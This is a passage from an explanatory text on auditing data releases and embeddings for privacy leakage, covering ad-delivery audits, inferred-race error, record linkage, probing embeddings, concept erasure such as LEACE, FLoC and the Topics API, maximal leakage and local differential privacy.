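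The method depends on choosing pairs that differ in only one relevant way. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared jobs that required the same qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. It found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but no such skew on LinkedIn. In a leak test, qualifications would be the permitted information and Facebook's skew would be conditional leakage.

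Similar claims have since reached courts and regulators. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta, alleging that it steered for-profit college ads to Black users. A court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the case that July, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the group. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether the claim is true. The Dutch national human rights institute found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads, a lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier tested Facebook with real job ads and gender-neutral images. Testing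 for gender is easier than testing for race because Facebook reports viewers' gender.

### When the auditor has to infer race

Only a few US states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, an auditor could use BISG to guess race from names and addresses and build the lists from the guesses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) works out how using such guesses would affect a test with paired ads.

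In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, 47% of those BISG labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. (In Xin and colleagues' study, which also used first names and covered different areas, only 22% of the voters labelled Black were white.) The paper proves that such errors leave the measured difference at zero if the platform treats both ads alike. Otherwise, they make the difference look smaller than it is.

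Suppose the platform shows a neutral ad to 10% of each group, but a job ad to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users. With correct labels and equal numbers in each group, the Black share of the audience would be 50% for the neutral ad and 43.5% for the job ad, a gap of 6.5 points. With BISG's labels, the gap would be about 2.2 points. If about 2,000 people saw each ad, the true gap would be about four standard errors, but the measured gap would be only 1.4, too small to be statistically significant.

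The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race and not to whatever causes BISG's errors. If the platform responds to neighbourhood, BISG can overstate the gap, as it did with insurance premiums.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses BISG's known error rates and the audience totals to estimate how many viewers of each race the ad reached. In their simulations, this detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. However, like other corrections for proxy error, it magnifies chance variation. The researchers acknowledge that their method accounts only for the average error, so the corrected test may produce more false alarms than its nominal 5%. Reaching more people would be safer, but in this example the auditor would need about eight times as many viewers to match the precision of correct labels.

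### Errors in the link

Any test that joins two files will get some links wrong and miss others, because names change, people move, and different people share a name.

Wrong links usually make leaks look smaller. If a share m of the links connect people to a random stranger's record, the measured excess is (1 − m) times the true excess. With 10% wrong links, a true excess of 3 points is measured as 2.7, so the auditor would estimate that the excess of diabetics is 13.5 points instead of 15.

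Missed links are more dangerous if the auditor counts people without a matching record as people without the outcome. Suppose 12.6% of the members of each of two cohorts used the pharmacy. The auditor finds 95% of these customers in one cohort but only 70% in the other, perhaps because its members often use a second email address. The measured rates are 12.0% and 8.8%. Dividing the gap by 0.20 gives an estimated difference of 16 points between the cohorts' shares of diabetics, though the true shares may be the same. To avoid this error, the auditor should find out which people both organisations have on file and compare outcomes only among them.

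Even then, the people who match may not be typical. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters. The voters Meta matched to accounts were about 43% Black and 57% white, so Black voters matched about three-quarters as often as white voters. An auditor who expected half of an ad's viewers to be Black could have mistaken this for a skew in delivery. Paired ads avoid this mistake because both ads target the same matched people.

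A related problem arises in Google Ads, which guesses users' gender and labels some "unknown". Corpus and Koenecke (2026) warn in *Into the Unknown* that these users are not a random sample. People who leave little trace online are more likely to be poor, and non-binary people are more likely to have no label. Working with a US state agency, the researchers found that its ads for small-business support went disproportionately to users labelled male. Most methods for auditing ad delivery leave out people without a label, so they cannot detect a skew that mainly affects them.

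### The privacy cost of linking

To run the pharmacy test, someone has to build a file that lists people's cohort numbers next to their purchases. If that file leaked, it could reveal far more about a person's health than the cohort number does. The people in it probably never agreed to let either organisation share their data for this purpose.

The Facebook audits avoided part of this problem because the researchers uploaded voter records that were already public, and Facebook did the matching and returned only totals. An auditor could similarly ask a pharmacy to do the matching and return only the number of customers in each cohort. Totals can still expose individuals, because someone could request a total, remove one person from the list and request it again to learn whether that person was counted. Meta makes this harder by reporting the size of a matched list as a range.

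Where no public file exists, the auditor may have to buy the identifiers. Corpus and Koenecke point out that an advertiser who wanted to use BISG on Google's users would need their surnames and home addresses, probably from data brokers. They argue that a government agency that bought such data could damage public trust and threaten the privacy of the people it was trying to help.

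## Testing embeddings with labels from elsewhere

Outcome records are a poor guide to what an embedding reveals, because a single X-ray shows so many signs of illness. A more direct test is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding, and measure how well it does. Training and scoring a probe requires embeddings from people whose attribute is known. The auditor doesn't have these labels, so they have to come from somewhere else, such as volunteers, a public dataset, invented inputs or another model.

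### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each person. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of numbers. The auditor trains the probe on some people and tests it on others.

The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half:

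AUROC = Pr(score with S > score without S) + ½ Pr(the two scores are equal).

Suppose a probe gives three patients with a chest tube scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives two patients without one scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a patient who has a tube with one who doesn't. The patient with the tube has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the attribute is, so it is easy to compare across attributes, but it doesn't show how sure an observer could be about any one patient.

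Testing on new people is essential. With 768 numbers per image, a linear probe can fit the labels of almost any 769 images perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new images of the same people is not enough. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, a study of brain recordings, Tai (2026) predicted features of the signal from embeddings. The score was 0.86 when the training and test recordings came from the same people, but about 0.48 when they came from different people.

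### A few volunteers

Probes can work with few labels. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried to identify who wrote a sentence from its embedding. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they could match sentences to hundreds of authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. They chose small samples because an attacker with plenty of labels would only be doing ordinary machine learning.

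An auditor could similarly ask some of the people in the release for their attribute. The main difficulty is chance variation. If the auditor tests the probe on 50 people with the attribute and 50 without, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.06 when there is no leak, so the AUROC has to reach about 0.6 before luck is unlikely to explain it. With 500 of each, 0.53 is enough. If 13% of people have the attribute, the auditor needs about 385 volunteers to find 50 who have it for the test, and more volunteers to train the probe.

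The auditor also has to assume that the attribute shows up in volunteers' embeddings the same way it does in everyone else's. Suppose most of the volunteers with diabetes come from one clinic with its own X-ray machine. The probe could score well by learning to detect the machine, even if diabetics in the whole release are spread evenly across all the machines.

### Public datasets and invented inputs

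If the model is public or the custodian lets the auditor query it, the auditor can run a labelled public dataset through it. Berke and Calacci did the equivalent for cohorts, using a browsing panel. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used three public models to compute embeddings of chest X-rays from 15,000 patients in CheXpert, a public collection that includes sex, age group and self-reported race. They then trained linear probes to predict each attribute from the patient's average embedding.

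This shows what the model can encode. To apply the result to a hospital's release, the auditor has to assume that the attribute leaves the same traces in the hospital's images as in the public ones. Differences in scanners, patients or treatment could make the attribute easier or harder to detect in the hospital's images. One check is to train the probe on one public dataset and test it on another. If the AUROC stays high across very different hospitals, it is more likely to stay high at another.

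The model may also handle the public images unusually well because it learned from them. RAD-DINO, one of the three models, was trained on data that included CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treat its results there as an upper bound.

Running the borrowed probe on the release adds no evidence. The probe will give patients different scores whether or not the scores are related to the attribute in that hospital, and the auditor has no labels to check them against.

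An auditor who invents the inputs can set the sensitive attribute instead of looking it up. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues did this in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* with models trained on tables of personal data. They invented records similar to a real one, changed only the sensitive value in each, such as "married" to "single", and measured how the model's confidence changed. The score they calculated from these changes required no true labels. Among the quarter of records with the highest scores, a standard attack guessed marital status correctly 83% of the time.

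An auditor of text embeddings could write several hundred patient notes in two versions, one mentioning diabetes, and check whether a probe can tell their embeddings apart. The test assumes that the edit resembles how the attribute appears in real inputs. Real notes about diabetics also differ in the drugs, diets and appointments they mention, so an embedding could reveal diabetes even if the note never names it. For some attributes, nobody knows what to edit. Askari and Golnari point out that models can detect race in chest X-rays although clinicians cannot.

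### Carrying a probe from one model to another

An auditor may have a probe that works on one model's embeddings while the custodian uses another model. The two models' embeddings are not directly comparable and may differ in length. The auditor can still use the probe by finding a formula that converts the custodian's embeddings into those of the probe's model.

Tai tested this with three models that turn EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity into embeddings. Using recordings from 13 of 20 people, Tai fitted one linear formula to predict features of the signal's frequency spectrum from one model's embeddings, and another to convert a second model's embeddings into those of the first. For the other seven people, Tai converted the second model's embeddings with the latter formula, then used the former to predict the spectral features.

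The score is the correlation between the predicted and true features, minus the highest correlation from random or shuffled embeddings. It was above zero in all six directions.

| Embeddings tested | Decoders carried over from the other two models | Decoder trained on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 0.43 (LaBraM), 0.44 (EEGPT) | 0.48 |
| LaBraM | 0.29 (BIOT), 0.24 (EEGPT) | 0.32 |
| EEGPT | 0.37 (BIOT), 0.37 (LaBraM) | 0.41 |

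The last column comes from separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but the carried-over decoders seem to have lost little performance. The weakest result, from EEGPT to LaBraM, had a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.41. The intervals come from five random splits of the same 20 people, so they show little about how much the results would vary in other groups.

Fitting the conversion requires running both models on the same recordings. In Tai's test, the auditor also had the features for those recordings and could have trained a decoder directly on the second model. Carrying a decoder over is more useful when somebody has published the decoder but not the labelled data behind it, because the auditor can fit the conversion on unlabelled recordings. The method assumes that both models encode the attribute in similar ways, and that the conversion works as well on the people in the release as on those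 in the auditor's recordings.

The features in this test were also properties of the signal that anyone with the recording could calculate, not personal facts such as a diagnosis. Tai came closer to a personal fact by training a probe directly on LaBraM's embeddings to predict which of five sleep stages a person was in. On new people, the probe averaged 51% accuracy across the stages, compared with 20% for guessing.

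Text embeddings can be converted from one model's format to another's without running both models on the same inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take two collections of embeddings, computed by different models from different texts, and train a neural network to translate each into the other's format. The translations must be hard to distinguish from real embeddings, preserve the distances between texts, and return to roughly the original numbers when translated back. An attacker who has only a stolen database of embeddings can then translate it into the format of a familiar model and compare each entry with that model's embeddings of words, such as the names of diseases. An auditor could do the same, using the disease names in place of labelled patients.

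How well the translation works depends heavily on the pair of models. Jha and colleagues tested it on batches of up to 8,192 hospital records. For one pair, every translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any other record's embedding, but for another pair only 1% were. So if the auditor's comparison finds nothing, poor translation may be the reason. The comparison also assumes that the attribute appears in the text, so it would work much better for a disease that a doctor wrote down than for the patient's race.

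### Tests that use no labels

An auditor without labels can sometimes use a specialised model instead. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) studied four models that devices such as smart speakers use to recognise sounds like alarms and coughing. To test whether the models' embeddings also identify the person speaking, the study computed a second embedding of each clip with a speaker-recognition model and measured the correlation between the two.

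The average correlation ranged from 0.65 for the model YAMNet to 0.73 for the model CLAP. CLAP also scored highest and YAMNet lowest in a labelled test. Given one two-second clip of each speaker, a probe identified the speaker of new clips 72% of the time with CLAP and 43% with YAMNet, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is weak evidence that the label-free measure works, because the study used only 100 clips of five people. The method searches for the combinations of embedding values that correlate best, which gives high correlations even for unrelated data. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of embeddings of this size would have an average correlation of about 0.4. The study also trained probes for gender. The CLAP probe was right every time, but the same five people appeared in training and testing, so it may have learned to tell these people apart rather than to detect gender.

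The method assumes that anything the two embeddings share is the sensitive attribute. But a speaker-recognition model may also pick up the microphone or background hum, which would look like a leak of identity if each person recorded at home.

Unsupervised maps arrange people by similarity without using any labels, and the auditor then looks for a pattern. In *SOMnibus*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) used self-organising maps, which assign each record to a cell in a grid so that similar records end up in the same or neighbouring cells. They applied the method to a survey of people's values and to US census data, after removing age and income. Positions on the map still followed the removed attribute, with rank correlations of up to 0.85. PCA and UMAP, which are more commonly used, typically gave correlations below 0.23.

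However, the researchers needed the true ages and incomes to calculate these correlations. An auditor without labels would see that people vary along some direction but would not know whether it reflects age, income or something harmless. The auditor would have to assume that the attribute is one of the main differences between people in the release, then check by asking a few people at each end of the map about it. Maps are therefore better for choosing which few people to label than for proving a leak.

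### Leakage or imputation?

Even if one of these substitutes works and a probe predicts chest tubes from X-ray embeddings with a high AUROC, the auditor still has to distinguish leakage from imputation. The probe may have detected only collapsed lungs, which are often treated with chest tubes.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, showed how easily researchers can confuse a leak from a model with imputation, which means guessing a missing fact from a person's other details. They repeated several published attacks that use a trained model to guess a missing fact about a person in its training data. For comparison, they trained a neural network to impute the same fact without access to the model. When the fact was race in US census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack 83%. The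 earlier attacks mostly relied on patterns that anyone with similar data could have found without the model.

The result changed when the attacker had less data. In Texas hospital records, where 28% of patients were Hispanic, the researchers picked the 100 patients each method rated most likely to be Hispanic and counted how many actually were.

| Records the attacker already had | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
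|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model. With 50 records, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, but using the model's internal values raised the success rate to 50%. Using the internal values this way is similar to probing an embedding, because the attacker looks for the values most strongly correlated with the attribute.

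Later work has used imputation as a benchmark. Kabir and colleagues count their defence as successful because attacks on the protected model do no better than imputation. They also found that attacks succeed more often on people whose attribute matches that of others with similar records, such as a married person whose details are typical of married people.

People disagree about whether imputation counts as a leak. Those who say it does not, like the defenders of medical research in the smoker example, argue that a pattern in the population is general knowledge. Jayaraman and Evans report that many researchers regard such inferences as "science" and not as a privacy risk. A second, practical argument is that every useful release would count as a leak if imputation did, because an embedding that helps doctors find collapsed lungs must reveal whatever a collapsed lung reveals (the next section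 describes a proof of this).

The opposing view, which Jayaraman and Evans attribute to the computer scientist Graham Cormode, is that an inference is a privacy risk if the model makes it more accurate, even for people who were not in the training data. A patient whose insurer learns of a past operation is no better off if the insurer deduced it from a diagnosis. Jayaraman and Evans largely agree, and think the inference is harmless only if the attacker already knew the population's patterns in full. The table shows how much a model can help an attacker who didn't.

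As with cohorts, how much an embedding leaks depends partly on what the recipient already knew, and a research hospital may know much more than an insurer. It therefore seems best to report both the total leak and the part that goes beyond the permitted information, since patients are exposed to the total and the custodian can reduce the excess without making the release useless.

### The imputation ceiling

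He and colleagues calculate how well someone could guess the attribute from the permitted information alone. Let W be a permitted yes-or-no fact, here a collapsed lung, and S a chest tube. Define

β = Pr(W = yes | S = yes) − Pr(W = yes | S = no).

The highest AUROC that W alone can achieve is ½ + |β|/2, which they call the imputation ceiling.

Their X-rays came from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so β is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886. To see why, take one random image with a tube and one without, and guess the tube from the diagnosis. The chance that only the image with the tube shows a collapsed lung, which makes the guess right, is 0.88 × 0.89, or 78%. The chance that both images have the same diagnosis, which is a tie, is about 20%. Counting ties as half gives 0.78 + 0.10, or about 0.88.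 (It is the same formula as the best balanced accuracy from a lender's yes-or-no decision, because the two measures are equal for a yes-or-no score.)

If the embedding reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis, no probe can beat the ceiling except by luck, so a probe that clearly beats it shows conditional leakage. A score below the ceiling is inconclusive, because the probe may be using the diagnosis badly and other information about tubes well.

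He and colleagues measure conditional leakage directly with the conditional AUROC, the average of the AUROCs within each diagnosis, weighted by the number of pairs available. A value of 0.5 means the probe found nothing beyond the diagnosis. The conditional AUROC can differ greatly from the ordinary AUROC.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 251 | 389 |
| No collapsed lung | 34 | 3,174 |

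About a million pairs combine an image that has a tube with one that doesn't, but the two images have the same diagnosis in only 20% of these pairs. The ordinary AUROC therefore mostly measures how well the probe separates diagnoses.

### A leak that a population-level test missed

Custodians sometimes try to remove an attribute from embeddings before releasing them. A common method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which makes the average embedding the same for people with and without the attribute. It first rescales the embeddings so that their numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable. It then finds the direction that separates the two averages, removes each embedding's component in that direction, and reverses the rescaling. In symbols,

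new E = E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ),

where E is the embedding, μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix, and P projects onto the direction to remove. On the data used to fit it, LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to RAD-DINO embeddings of the Dunedin X-rays and then ran two common checks. A linear probe for tubes, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5. The best attack on new patients, using either a linear probe or an MLP, reached 0.804. This was below the 0.886 ceiling, so the embeddings appeared to reveal no more than the diagnosis did. But when they compared patients with the same diagnosis, an attack reached 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), well above the 0.578 they had set as the limit for chance.

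| AUROC | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE also made the embeddings much less useful for finding collapsed lungs with a linear probe, for a reason that helps explain the leak. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs averages 1 for patients who have one and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with tubes then average 0.88 and the others 0.11, because their rates of collapsed lungs differ. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If it keeps the one-point difference between diagnoses, it must lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis. The score can then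 be used to help tell which patients with the same diagnosis have tubes, which was not possible before.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the diagnosis and the attribute are associated, and a linear probe can still predict the diagnosis from the embeddings, then the averages cannot be equal both in the whole population and within each diagnosis. In the real data, LEACE reduced leakage within diagnoses overall, because the original embeddings contained so much information about tubes. But it made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with tubes than in those without.

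The researchers' alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It removes up to two directions instead of one. The custodian needs both labels to fit it, but can then apply the same formula to every image without knowing the diagnosis. TC-LEACE reduced the loss of accuracy for linear probes by about three-quarters and left about as much leakage within diagnoses as LEACE did. It would look like the worse protection in a test on all patients, at 0.857 compared with 0.804 for LEACE, because it leaves the permitted link between diagnosis and tube in place.

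Another published method computes the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without the attribute, then subtracts it from each embedding. With three models, this increased an MLP's conditional AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with leaving the embeddings unchanged.

To see how common the problem is, He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, using four general-purpose image models. The images came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90, and 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage remained. However, the ordinary and conditional AUROCs differed by only about 0.003 on average, and by about 0.01 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. The ordinary test is therefore misleading mainly when the permitted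 fact and the sensitive one are closely linked. The evidence for such a closely linked pair in a realistic release comes from one pair of facts at one hospital, where each test set had only 34 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung.

### What an auditor without the labels can claim

He and colleagues took the position of a custodian who knew which of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube. They used the tube labels to fit the erasure, train the attacks, calculate the ceiling and score the results. An outside auditor would need a public dataset that records both collapsed lungs and tubes. If the hospital has altered its embeddings, the auditor would also need the hospital to alter the public images' embeddings in the same way, since a probe trained on unaltered embeddings may not work on altered ones.

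The auditor could then say that, on the public images, the embeddings reveal which patients with the same diagnosis have chest tubes. Applying that result to the hospital's own patients would still require assuming that tubes look the same in both sets of images.

The auditor also should not compare an AUROC from one hospital with a ceiling from another. If 60% of patients with tubes and 15% of the others had collapsed lungs at a second hospital, the ceiling there would be 0.725, compared with 0.886 in Dunedin. An AUROC of 0.80 would then prove conditional leakage at the second hospital but not in Dunedin. The conditional AUROC is safer to apply to another hospital because it doesn't depend directly on how closely tubes and collapsed lungs are linked, although it still depends on what the images look like.

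### Why a failed probe does not clear an embedding

A probe can fail because it is too simple. In the CelebA tests, linear probes trained after LEACE scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new people, while MLPs trained on the same embeddings scored 0.86 to 0.90. Simple probes can also fail when nothing has been erased. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn to match X-rays with text. For almost all of them, a method that guesses a patient's race from the most similar embeddings did little better than chance. Linear probes also failed on some models, but an MLP could still predict race.

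More flexible probes also have limits, since they need more labels and there is always a stronger one to try. He and colleagues used a small set of validation patients to choose between a linear probe and an MLP, and for two of their three X-ray models they sometimes picked the weaker probe. For one of these models, choosing this way gave a conditional AUROC of 0.65, while the MLP alone gave 0.73.

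A probe given only the embedding cannot detect every leak. Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung and, independently, half have a chest tube. One number in the embedding is 1 if the patient has exactly one of the two, and 0 otherwise. Half of the patients with a 1 have a tube, and so do half of those with a 0, so the number alone gives no information about the tube. But anyone who also knows whether the patient has a collapsed lung can work out whether the patient has a tube. An auditor should therefore give the probe whatever other information a recipient of the embedding is likely to have.

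Like balanced accuracy, the AUROC can hide leaks that affect few people. Suppose 2% of people with a disease have an unmistakable sign of it in their embeddings, and the other 98% have embeddings indistinguishable from those of healthy people. The AUROC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which most auditors would treat as chance, yet an attacker could identify the 2% with certainty. Jayaraman and Evans therefore recommend checking how often the most confident predictions are right. The auditor should also calculate the AUROC separately for each diagnosis, hospital and age group where there are enough labels.

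A null result for one attribute also doesn't show that the embeddings are safe in other ways. Askari and Golnari tested whether patients whose sex, race or age was easier to predict from their embeddings were also easier to identify as part of a classifier's training data. They found almost no relationship, and removing the demographic information that linear probes could use did not make patients harder to identify. Tai similarly found in the EEG embeddings that adding enough noise reduced the rate at which an attacker could match BIOT recordings to known people from over 90% to 26%, but the attacker could still predict features of the signal.

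An auditor can make a null result more informative by checking that the probe can detect a known attribute. If the public dataset records sex, for example, the auditor can train the same probe to predict it from the same number of labelled patients. If the model is known to encode sex and the probe still can't predict it, the probe's failure to find the sensitive attribute is little evidence against a leak. If the probe does predict sex, a leak that is equally easy to detect is unlikely, at least in the public data, though a fainter one remains possible.

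## Guarantees that hold for any attribute

Every test so far checks for leaks of a particular attribute, such as race or diabetes. A release that passes for both could still leak pregnancy, debt or sexual orientation, and nobody can list every fact that people might want to keep private. Some checks don't require the auditor to name an attribute. They depend only on how many people share each released value, or on how the custodian computes it, so they need no labels.

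### Large groups with one thing in common

The simplest check is k-anonymity, for which the auditor counts the people in each cohort. FLoC required at least 2,000 people per cohort. But even in a large cohort, everyone can have the same value of the sensitive attribute.

Suppose 13% of a million people have diabetes, and a custodian sorts everyone into 500 cohorts of 2,000. The custodian could spread the diabetics evenly, so that every cohort is 13% diabetic. It could also put all of them in 65 cohorts and everyone else in the other 435, so that a person's cohort number reveals whether they have diabetes. An auditor who only counts the members of each cohort can't tell these assignments apart, because both produce 500 cohorts of 2,000.

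Berke and Calacci repeat Google's example of a cohort made up only of people who have visited a website about a rare medical condition. Inferring a member's sensitive attribute from this kind of uniformity is called a homogeneity attack.

Group size does offer some protection for very rare attributes. If only 100 of the million people have a disease, they can make up at most 5% of a cohort of 2,000. But at that maximum, a cohort member's probability of having the disease would still be 500 times the base rate of 0.01%.

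### Recognising people by their cohort sequences

k-anonymity also weakens over time if people get a new cohort each week. Berke and Calacci illustrate this with six devices, which the system divides into two cohorts of three every week. After two weeks, only one device has been in cohort 1 both times, and only one has been in cohort 2 both times. After three weeks, all six devices have different sequences, although no cohort ever had fewer than three members.

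In the researchers' browsing panel, more than 50% of cohort sequences were unique after three weeks and more than 95% after four. A tracking company present on many websites could have stored each visitor's sequence on each site and used it to recognise the same person elsewhere, without third-party cookies. Browser details such as settings would have made this faster.

A larger population would not have helped much, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 33,872 cohorts, there are about 1.1 billion possible two-week sequences, compared with an estimated 102 million devices in Google's trial. If the cohorts had been equally large and every device had moved at random each week, about 91% of devices would have had a unique sequence after two weeks. Real sequences would have taken longer to become unique, because people return to many of the same sites.

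This test needs only the cohort numbers, but it measures identification rather than attribute leaks. Giving everyone a permanent random number would make every user identifiable and reveal nothing about diabetes. If a system instead put diabetics in one cohort and everyone else in another, it would reveal whether each user has diabetes without identifying anyone. Identification can still expose an attribute indirectly, for example if a tracker recognises the same person on a news site and a pharmacy's site.

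### The Topics API

Researchers have run similar tests on Topics, FLoC's replacement. Each week, the browser sorted the sites its user visited by topic, using a list of 469, and chose the top five. A website that requested a topic got one of the five at random 95% of the time, and a random topic from the whole list the other 5%. Two websites often got different topics for the same person, which made it harder to match visitors across sites.

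*A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) simulated the API with the browsing histories of 1,207 people in Germany. Each week, at least 93% of them had a set of top five topics that nobody else had. But websites saw only part of that set, and the chance of matching a person across two sites was 2% after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (Dick, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) used Google's data on 10 million users and found a match rate below 1% after four weeks. These results are compatible, because it is much harder to pick one person out of 10 million than out of 1,207.

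Neither figure measures how much a topic reveals about a sensitive attribute. Suppose 30% of diabetics have cooking among their top five topics, and 10% of other people do. A website that sees this topic should roughly triple its estimate of the odds that the visitor is diabetic, even if it can never match the visitor to anyone on another site. Beugin and McDaniel point out that leaving sensitive subjects off the list of topics does not rule out such correlations.

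Google announced in its October 2025 *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that it would retire Topics and most related technologies, citing low adoption. Xiao (2025) noted in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that Chrome had also decided to keep third-party cookies, so advertisers could keep using them. By June 2026, the share of page loads that used Topics had fallen from 13% to 4.9%, and Xiao proposed replacing the Topics code with a non-working stub in Chrome 152.

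### Maximal leakage

A different approach is to calculate the worst that a release could do for any attribute. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage by comparing how often the best possible guesser is right with and without the release. Let X be everything about a person that the system uses, such as a browsing history. The maximal leakage L, in bits, is given by

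2^L = the largest value, over every attribute S, of Pr(correct guess of S with R) ÷ Pr(correct guess of S without R).

S can be any fact related to the release only through X, including one that nobody has thought of. It would be impossible to try every such attribute, but the paper proves that the answer has a simple formula:

2^L = Σ_r max_x Pr(R = r | X = x).

For each possible output, the auditor finds the probability that the input most likely to produce it does so, then adds up these probabilities. Suppose a system has two cohorts, and each browser reports its true cohort 75% of the time and the other one 25% of the time. The sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and its base-2 logarithm gives a leakage of 0.58 bits. If someone could guess an attribute correctly for 50% of people without the cohort number, they could guess it correctly for at most 1.5 × 50% = 75% with it.

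The auditor needs to know the algorithm and which inputs are possible, but not how common each input is. The limit also holds if the attacker chooses which attribute to guess after seeing the release, or gets several guesses.

FLoC assigned each browsing history to one cohort with probability 1, so the sum is the number of cohorts, 33,872, or about 15 bits. Knowing the cohort number could therefore make a correct guess up to 33,872 times as likely.

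For a yes-or-no attribute like diabetes, such a limit can't distinguish a version of FLoC that reveals the attribute completely from one that reveals nothing about it. Someone who guesses that nobody has diabetes is already right about 87% of people. Full disclosure would raise this to 100%, a factor of only 1.15, so a limit has to be below about 0.2 bits to rule it out. But even a system with just two cohorts and no randomness has a maximal leakage of one bit.

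Maximal leakage also averages over outputs, so it can be low even when rare outputs reveal a lot. Suppose a system collects a yes-or-no answer from each user, publishes the answers of a random one in 1,000, and publishes a blank for the rest. The sum is 0.999 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 1.001, or about 0.001 bits, even though the system fully reveals the answer of one user in 1,000. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes a stricter variant, pointwise maximal leakage, which measures how much each output reveals.

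### Adding noise to each person's output

Local differential privacy limits what every output can reveal. The custodian, or the person's own device, adds randomness to each person's output so that, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output r,

Pr(R = r | X = x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R = r | X = x′).

With ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one person as for another. The same is true of any two groups of people, because a group's probability of getting an output is the average of its members' probabilities. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply or divide the odds of any attribute by at most e^ε.

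If 13% of people have diabetes, the odds are 0.149. With ε = 1, one output can raise the odds to at most 0.406 (a probability of 29%) or lower them to no lower than 0.055 (5%). The calculation is the same for any attribute with a base rate of 13%. As with maximal leakage, the guarantee requires that the attribute be related to the output only through the person's input.

| Epsilon | Highest probability, base rate 1% | Base rate 13% | Base rate 50% |
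|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 29% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 75% | 95% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

A large epsilon therefore guarantees very little. Topics, for example, satisfied the definition by giving random answers 5% of the time. By Dick and colleagues' formula, a topic in a user's top five had a 19.01% chance of being the answer, and any other topic had a 0.0107% chance. The ratio is about 1,780, so ε was about 7.5 for each answer. If 1% of users had a certain topic in their top five, a website that received that topic could be about 95% sure the answer was not random.

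The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If a browser reports a new cohort each week with fresh noise and ε = 1, four reports together have an ε of up to 4. An observer's estimate of the chance that the user has diabetes could rise from 13% to as much as 89%.

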